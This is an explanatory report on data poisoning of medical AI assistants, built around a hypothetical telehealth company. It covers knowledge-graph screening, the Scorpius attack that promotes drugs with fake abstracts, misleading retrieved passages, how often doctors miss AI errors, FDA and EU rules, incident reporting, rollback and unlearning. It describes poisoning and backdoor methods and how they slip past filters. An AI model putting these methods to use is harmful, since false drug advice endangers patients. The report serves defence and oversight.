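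### Why most flags in service would be wrong

A precision of 80% holds only for the mix of harmful and harmless text in the test. To apply the result to Larkfield, we need the false alarm rate, $f$, the share of harmless items that the screen flags. If a share $\pi$ of the test items were harmful, then

$$f = R\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Neither the abstract of Alber and colleagues' paper nor Artsi and colleagues' review gives $\pi$. If we assume that half the test passages were harmful, $f$ is about 23%. The following table applies this rate and the recall of 91.9% to 10,000 answers:

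| Harmful share of answers | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,595 | 1,128 | 80% |
| 20% | 1,838 | 1,806 | 50% |
| 2% | 184 | 2,212 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 2,255 | 0.4% |

If 2% of answers were harmful, which is also only an illustration, the screen would raise 12 false alarms for every correct flag. This result depends on the assumed share of harmful passages in the test. If only a fifth of them were harmful, the same published figures would imply a false alarm rate of 5.6%, and a quarter of the flags would be correct.

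Larkfield's doctors would need about 40 hours to read these 2,396 flagged answers at one minute each, and they might well start dismissing flags after a few dozen false alarms. The company could instead flag an answer only if the graph contains an entry that contradicts it, such as a listed contraindication. Suppose this narrower rule caught 60% of harmful answers and flagged 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 218 of the 10,000 answers, and 55% of those flags would be correct, but it would miss 80 harmful answers instead of 16.

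Software could also withhold doubtful answers and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues tried withholding between 5% and 50% of GPT-4o's answers to exam questions. Withholding the answers with the lowest FAITH scores raised accuracy on the remaining questions more than withholding those the model was least sure of. The advantage could be greater for a poisoned model, since training may have made it confident in the false claim. However, the software could withhold a correct answer from a patient with an urgent question.

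For drug interactions, Larkfield has the simpler option of running a conventional interaction checker on the patient's medication list and any drug named in the message, whatever the assistant writes. In the comparison described earlier, such checkers found far more interactions than GPT-4 did. Running the checker would also catch an answer that leaves out the warning, provided both drugs appear in the record or the message.

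### Scorpius

A knowledge graph can contain false claims too. Developers build some graphs by running software over millions of papers and adding a link wherever a sentence relates two concepts. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested an attack on such a graph in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). (They are not the group that poisoned GPT-4o's vaccine advice.) Their system, Scorpius, uses language models to write a fake abstract that makes a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

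The graph came from 3,818,528 papers and covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software used the graph to rank all the drugs by predicted relevance to each disease. Adding one malicious abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

One fake abstract among 3.8 million can have this effect because the attacker chooses a link that is missing from the graph. When papers disagree about how two concepts are related, the software uses the most common relation, so a single fake can't override many real papers, but it is the only evidence if no other paper has linked the two concepts. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, which fits the earlier calculation for subjects with little correct text.

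The result doesn't apply directly to screening answers, because Scorpius changed a ranking, whereas Alber and colleagues' screen checks for a particular relation. To avoid detection, Scorpius may link the drug to a gene involved in the disease rather than to the disease itself. A search for "drug treats disease" would still find nothing, but a checker that follows longer paths, as FAITH does, could find support for the false claim. The graph also had no relations between drugs, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could hide a drug interaction.

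Filtering helped only partly. At its strictest setting, the researchers' filter greatly reduced the attack's effect but also removed many real links. When they used GPT-4 as the filter, 78.2% of the malicious papers passed even a strict threshold. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more types of concepts were more resistant, but the attack still worked on the largest when filtering was weak.

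Curated graphs avoid this route if people decide which relations to include. The Unified Medical Language System, for example, draws on established vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, which many health systems use for their records. Uploading a fake abstract doesn't change these vocabularies, so an attacker would have to mislead their editors or gain access to the editors' systems. But editors take time to add new drugs and interactions. Larkfield should ask a supplier where the links in its graph come from, and leave out any links that software extracted from papers without review.

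### Retrieval as a correction and a new risk

Retrieval can correct a poisoned model's answers without further training. If the software finds the current simvastatin label and gives it to the model with the patient's question, the input includes the warning about clarithromycin. A model trained to use supplied documents should then be more likely to repeat the warning. The false claim is still in the weights, so it can reappear whenever the search misses the label or the model fails to use it.

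A document can also mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, tested this with exam questions. For each question, a language model wrote a misleading passage supporting a particular wrong answer, for example by citing an outdated guideline or reversing a contraindication. These passages cut the accuracy of models without any safeguard from 85.7% to 33.3%. False chains of reasoning cut accuracy less, from 86.2% to 59.1%.

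A medically trained reviewer checked 196 of the passages and chains of reasoning. The reviewer judged that 94% were at least partly plausible, subtle and supportive of a wrong answer, but that only 33% fully met all three criteria. Thirteen supported the correct answer.

Zhang, Zeng and Xin's proposed defence, Med-TrustRouter, produces five candidate answers to each question. In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered directly, with the retrieved passage, after reviewing a supplied chain of reasoning, and after weighing the passage against its own knowledge. A second model, glm-5, checked the direct answer to produce the fifth candidate and also judged whether the passage was trustworthy. A small statistical model then estimated the chance that each candidate was correct and gave it the score

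$$s_a=(\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_0)-\lambda\hat\sigma_a$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the estimated chance that candidate $a$ is correct, $\hat\mu_0$ is the same for the direct answer, $\hat\sigma_a$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Suppose the direct answer has an 80% chance of being correct and the retrieval answer 86%, with an uncertainty of 0.08. The retrieval answer's score is $0.06-0.02=0.04$. The system normally keeps the direct answer unless another candidate's score is high enough. If glm-5 judges the passage trustworthy, however, the system skips this test and picks one of the two answers based on outside material.

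| Method | Poisoned passages | PubMedQA | Average of seven tests | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.4% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 54.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Plain retrieval did better here than the 33.3% above, perhaps partly because its prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unsafe. Retrieval helped most on PubMedQA's questions about research abstracts, and added at most about one percentage point on MedQA and MedMCQA.

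Med-TrustRouter's main advantage was that none of its results were very weak. Two older methods, Astute RAG and InstructRAG, did better on the poisoned passages, and Med-TrustRouter's average lead over InstructRAG could be due to chance. In the four tests with poisoned material, Med-TrustRouter replaced between 4% and 13% of correct direct answers with wrong ones. It needed about 5.8 model calls per question. All the main tests were multiple-choice.

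The more serious problem for Larkfield is that the experiment used a solver nobody had deliberately poisoned. Keeping the direct answer when in doubt makes sense if the model is sound and the documents may be false. If the assistant is poisoned, the same rule could lead it to keep a false claim even when a correct drug label contradicts it. The second model might catch the error, but only if it hasn't learned the same claim.

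Larkfield could reduce both risks by retrieving only from drug labels and guidelines that it obtains from regulators and checks for tampering. It would also have to give a deliberately poisoned copy of its assistant the correct label and count how often the copy still gives the false answer.

### What Larkfield's doctors can catch

Larkfield's doctors review only the replies they sign, so they can't stop a false claim in an answer the assistant gives directly to a patient.

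Even doctors who review drafts miss many errors. In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they submitted 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

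Wrong advice can also make doctors misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

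| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages can't be applied directly to drafted messages, because the radiologists were reading images and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a usable assistant would produce. But experience reduced the effect without removing it, so having senior doctors sign the replies wouldn't solve the problem. Adding explanations may not help either, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce misplaced trust and sometimes increase it.

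Studies of real practice are more reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't, and found no sign that doctors had copied the assessments. Neither result shows how often doctors would catch a false statement, because a doctor can shorten a draft or make it friendlier and still leave a wrong drug recommendation in it.

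Checking by clinicians can work very well in some settings. It reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation. One likely reason is that a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain. Larkfield's doctors don't have that advantage when they check a drug interaction they have never heard of. According to the same paper, omissions are also harder to spot than false statements.

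Telemedicine makes checking harder because the doctor may see only a short message and an incomplete record. If another clinic prescribed the clarithromycin, Larkfield's medication list may not include it. A doctor can catch advice that contradicts the record or common medical knowledge, but not a danger that depends on a drug nobody mentioned. A doctor also can't tell from a single reply that the model has a backdoor.

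Sending flagged answers to doctors therefore doesn't guarantee that the doctors will stop the harmful ones. In the example with 10,000 answers, 200 are harmful and the graph screen flags 184 of them. If doctors catch only a third of the errors they see, they will stop about 61 harmful answers. At the same rate, they would stop about 67 by reading all 10,000 without a screen. Flags alone save a lot of reading but don't make doctors better at recognising errors.

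Larkfield could improve on this by showing the doctor why the software flagged an answer. A warning such as "the simvastatin label lists clarithromycin as contraindicated", with the relevant passage beside the draft, would let a doctor who doesn't know about the interaction check it in a few seconds. The warning would protect other patients only if the doctor also reported the false answer, because correcting one draft doesn't change the model.

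## Approving updates, reporting harm and withdrawing a model

Suppose a Larkfield doctor reports the assistant's false answer about simvastatin and clarithromycin, which it learned from the 250 false examples in its last update. Whether the law treats the assistant as a medical device largely determines what Larkfield had to do before releasing that update and what it must do now.

### An update under a change control plan

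In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and often needs authorisation again for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains a model every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains.

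The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will manage data, retrain, test and release the new version, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, officials stress that the plan is optional and describe how a company should use it. The company first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether the update followed the plan's methods and met the plan's pass marks. If so, the company records the change in its own files and releases the update. Otherwise it will usually need a new application.

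Larkfield's plan might be to add new drug labels and doctor-signed replies every three months, and to release the updated model if its score on medical exam questions falls by no more than one point. The poisoned update could pass, because its data are of the planned type and its exam score holds up. The FDA never sees the 250 false answers, because it reviewed the plan and not the data for each update. If the plan had also required correct answers on a list of dangerous drug combinations, the update would have failed.

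Some of the guidance's recommendations help against poisoning. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the 2025 version replaced, recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. A contractor who corrupts Larkfield's training examples would then find it harder to corrupt the test answers too. But the guidance also says that test data should typically represent the intended patients, and a representative sample may contain neither a rare drug combination nor a backdoor's trigger.

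The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that, under the current guidance, update procedures should cover cybersecurity and monitoring after release. The company should state how often it will monitor the device, what would trigger action and how it would return to an earlier version. It should look for harm to patients, gradual changes in performance and worse results in particular patient groups.

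The FDA's summary of the current guidance doesn't mention data poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed policies as of late 2025, argue that the agency's framework mainly addresses gradual changes in performance, not attacks. They want companies to test resistance to poisoning before authorisation and throughout use. However, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime lists data poisoning among cybersecurity risks. FDA guidance is generally not binding, so Larkfield could propose other ways to show that its updates are safe.

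### Assistants that US device law leaves out

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a guide from the training body CITI Program describe:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
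2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a clinician's decision without driving it.
4. It lets the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

Larkfield's assistant does two jobs, and the same poisoned weights could need authorisation for one but not the other. Drafting replies for doctors could qualify for the exclusion if each draft shows its reasons and sources. Answering patients directly probably couldn't, because the exclusion is for software that health professionals use. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that the agency's policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device, and CITI Program calls such software "generally device territory".

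The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who sees the reasons can judge the recommendation. A poisoned model can supply a false reason as fluently as a true one, and doctors already miss many errors in drafted replies. This weakness predates the 2026 revision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

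Whether a general chatbot is a medical device depends mostly on the use its developer intends and advertises. It doesn't become one just because people ask it about their drugs. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises makers of wellness software to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management (*FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*). But consumers have come to use general chatbots as health tools by default because healthcare organisations have adopted AI cautiously, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

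If a developer trained a general chatbot on the same 250 false answers, the developer could release the update without a change control plan or FDA review. It might test the model more thoroughly than Larkfield does, but it could also change or drop those tests without asking the FDA.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning. The article would therefore cover both Larkfield's fine-tuning examples and the open model it downloaded. It also covers the update loop, because makers of systems that keep learning while in use must reduce the risk that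 biased outputs influence later inputs.

Accidental contamination isn't an attack, but Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Neither article specifies how many questions a company must ask a model about a drug, or what rate of false answers is acceptable. Abtahi and colleagues similarly complain that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices.

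The AI Act builds on medical device law instead of adding a separate approval. A medical assistant is high-risk if it is a device that an outside body must assess before sale. European device law normally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The assessors, called notified bodies, check the Act's requirements in the same procedure. For a system that continues to learn, changes that its maker specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification under the Act. This resembles the FDA's plan and has the same weakness if the pass marks are too general.

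Article 15 doesn't yet bind Larkfield. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

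Until then, a European version of the assistant must meet medical device law, which requires makers to manage risks and monitor their products but has no equivalent list of attacks on training data.

A general chatbot without a stated medical purpose normally falls outside European device law too. The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. Those duties don't require a notified body to approve each update.

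The United Kingdom's device regulator, the MHRA, has published non-binding guiding principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. International rules may converge further. *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs)*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, reports that an international forum of device regulators posted guidance on these plans in September 2026.

### Whether privacy law prevents an audit

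Abtahi and colleagues argue that the laws that protect patients' privacy can also protect an attacker. To detect their hypothetical campaign of scripted clinic visits, for example, a hospital would need a legal basis for comparing patients' visits, but only that comparison could produce the evidence needed to establish the legal basis.

Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital can use its own records without asking patients for permission if the use is for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, auditing and fraud detection. Abtahi and colleagues mention ethics board approval and the removal of identifying details as conditions for using data in "operations or research", but these conditions mainly concern research. Checking a training batch for coordinated false notes would plausibly count as quality assessment or auditing, although HIPAA doesn't mention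 poisoning.

HIPAA is more restrictive when several hospitals want to compare identifiable records. One hospital can share them for another's quality checks or fraud detection only if both have or had a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. If an attacker sent each recruit to a different health system, no hospital could easily see the whole pattern. Privacy law would be an obstacle to sharing the identifiable records, though hospitals could still compare records without identifying details.

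Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a general legal basis for using personal data and a further exception for health data. Abtahi and colleagues point to two provisions that could permit security monitoring, and both have limits:

- Article 6 allows processing for legitimate interests, but public authorities can't rely on this for their official tasks. A public hospital would need another basis, such as a task in the public interest.
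- Article 9 allows the use of health data to ensure the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, but only on the basis of EU or national law. The duty to monitor a device after sale might provide that basis for a regulated assistant. It is less clear what would provide it for an unregulated one.

They also cite Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This restriction should rarely prevent an audit, because software that leaves a suspicious note out of a training set, or sends it to a human reviewer, doesn't decide anything about the patient's care.

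Both laws therefore make some audits harder without banning them, as Abtahi and colleagues accept. Many checks don't require comparing patients. For example, Larkfield can check the 250 false answers against a drug label without knowing who asked the questions.

Deletion may cause more trouble. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping identifiable data longer than necessary, but investigators can't read a note that a hospital has deleted. Larkfield could delete the text but keep each example's hash, source and date to show which batch it belonged to, although this record may itself count as personal data.

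### Reporting harm

In the United States, a device maker must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again, so Larkfield might have to report the false answer even if no patient has been hurt. European device makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. Neither rule requires the company to prove first that somebody poisoned the model.

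Users of a general chatbot have no equivalent system. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot's advice harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform. They start with the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet, asked ChatGPT about it and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned only days later that he had consulted ChatGPT and couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what it had told him.

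Users can often reopen or copy their own conversations, and the GDPR gives Europeans a right to obtain their personal data, so the claim that no outside record exists is slightly too strong. But a patient may have deleted the conversation, or may never connect an injury with an answer from weeks earlier. A conversation also seldom shows everything an investigator needs, such as the exact model version and whether the software used a web search.

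DeVerna and colleagues propose several changes:

- Users should have a right to their own health conversations with an AI system, so that they can show them to a doctor.
- A system like the one for drug side effects should collect and investigate harmful answers, including those that companies flag internally.
- Independent researchers should have continuing access to systems in use, across languages and patient groups.
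- Lawmakers should extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

They don't trust companies to report on themselves, because the companies would then decide which harms count. They also warn that legal rights to data may not be enough, since large platforms have fallen well short of what similar European access rules require. On liability, they cite a preliminary German court ruling from May 2026 that treated false statements in Google's AI summaries as Google's own. The case concerned damage to publishers' reputations, so the ruling only indirectly supports liability for medical harm.

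Pooling reports could help reveal poisoning in particular. Suppose 50 companies use the same poisoned open model, and 2,000 patients a year ask each company's assistant about the two drugs. If half get the false answer, 5% of those patients act on it, 10% of those who act suffer noticeable harm, and one in five of those harmed reports it, each company receives one report a year. A shared register would receive 50, all about the same two drugs. Reports would still miss most cases, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats counts from incident databases as lower limits for the same reason.

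Investigators can't tell from a cluster of reports whether the cause was poisoning, accidental contamination or an ordinary shared error. To find out, they would need the models and their training records. DeVerna and colleagues mention poisoned models as one of several sources of invisible harm but present no case in which poisoning injured a patient.

### Returning to a clean version

Larkfield shouldn't wait to find out who wrote the false answers before it withdraws the model. It can switch patients to an earlier version in minutes if it has kept the weights, the software settings and the documents used for retrieval. The harder question is which version to choose. Suppose its records show this:

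| Version | Training started from | New data | Affected by the false answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Open model | Drug labels and guidelines | No |
| 8 | Version 7 | Doctor-signed replies | No |
| 9 | Version 8 | Batch with the 250 false answers | Yes |
| 10 | Version 9 | New ratings and notes | Yes, through version 9's weights |

A search of version 10's new data might find nothing wrong, so the records must show which model each version started from as well as which data it added. They should also show which model wrote any generated examples.

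Version 8 is the latest clean version, but it may lack warnings that regulators have issued since. Larkfield should test it against current drug labels before relying on it, and could run a conventional interaction checker alongside it. If no clean version is good enough, the company should switch off the affected function and send patients to a doctor or pharmacist. In the United States, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days.

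The next task is to find the patients, for which Larkfield needs a log of each question and answer, with the time and model version. Ballard Spahr notes that every new version of a device needs a unique identifier, and recording it with each answer would make the search easier. If 500 patients asked about the two drugs while versions 9 and 10 were in use, the company should review all 500 conversations, not just those that contain the exact false sentence. Doctors should first contact patients whose records list both drugs, then check for patients with a prescription for one of them from another clinic.

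An exception in HIPAA lets a hospital give patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product to report harm, track the product or carry out a recall. That exception wouldn't cover an assistant outside the FDA's authority, but the hospital could still contact its own patients as part of their care. The developer of a general chatbot may not know who its users are, and may already have deleted their conversations.

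Larkfield also has to pause the update loop until it has checked the ratings, signed drafts and notes from versions 9 and 10. It can then retrain from version 8 or the open model and repeat the release tests. A backdoor would be harder to deal with, because Larkfield might not know which patients' messages had contained the trigger.

### What unlearning can guarantee

Retraining takes time and money, so researchers have developed methods to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. They call this machine unlearning. If $D$ is the full dataset, $F$ is the set of examples to remove, $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the removal method, exact unlearning means that

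$$U(A(D),F)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus F)$$

$D\setminus F$ is the dataset without those examples. Training is partly random, so the sign in the middle means that both sides produce the same possible models with the same probabilities.

Retraining without $F$ meets this standard by definition. Larkfield could reduce the computation needed for retraining by training a separate adapter on each data source, always starting from the open model, and combining the adapters' outputs. It would then need to retrain only the adapter whose source contained the false answers. But each adapter would be trained on less data, which could make the assistant worse. The guarantee would also fail if one adapter had been trained on another's answers.

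Most unlearning methods for large language models are approximate. A simple one reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the false answers. This makes those sentences less likely, but the model may still repeat the claim in other words or fail to give the correct warning. Changing the weights too much can also damage unrelated answers. Mathematicians can prove limits on how much influence the false data still has after approximate unlearning in some simple models, but no such proof exists for any practical method on a full-size language model.

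*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of various kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Newer methods may do better, but a company would need to show this for its own model, and passing a test would not prove that the claim was gone.

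Even exact unlearning removes only the examples that someone has identified. Suppose 400 of Larkfield's examples mention both drugs and 250 of those are false, and the engineers find and remove 200 of the false ones. The share that is false falls from 62.5% to 25%, so the model may still repeat the claim. If the false examples share a rare trigger, the remaining 50 could still be enough to create a backdoor.

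A company also can't withdraw copies of a model that it doesn't control. If the false claim came from the open model that Larkfield downloaded, that model's developer can take down the file and warn its users, but every other company with a copy must decide for itself whether to stop using it.
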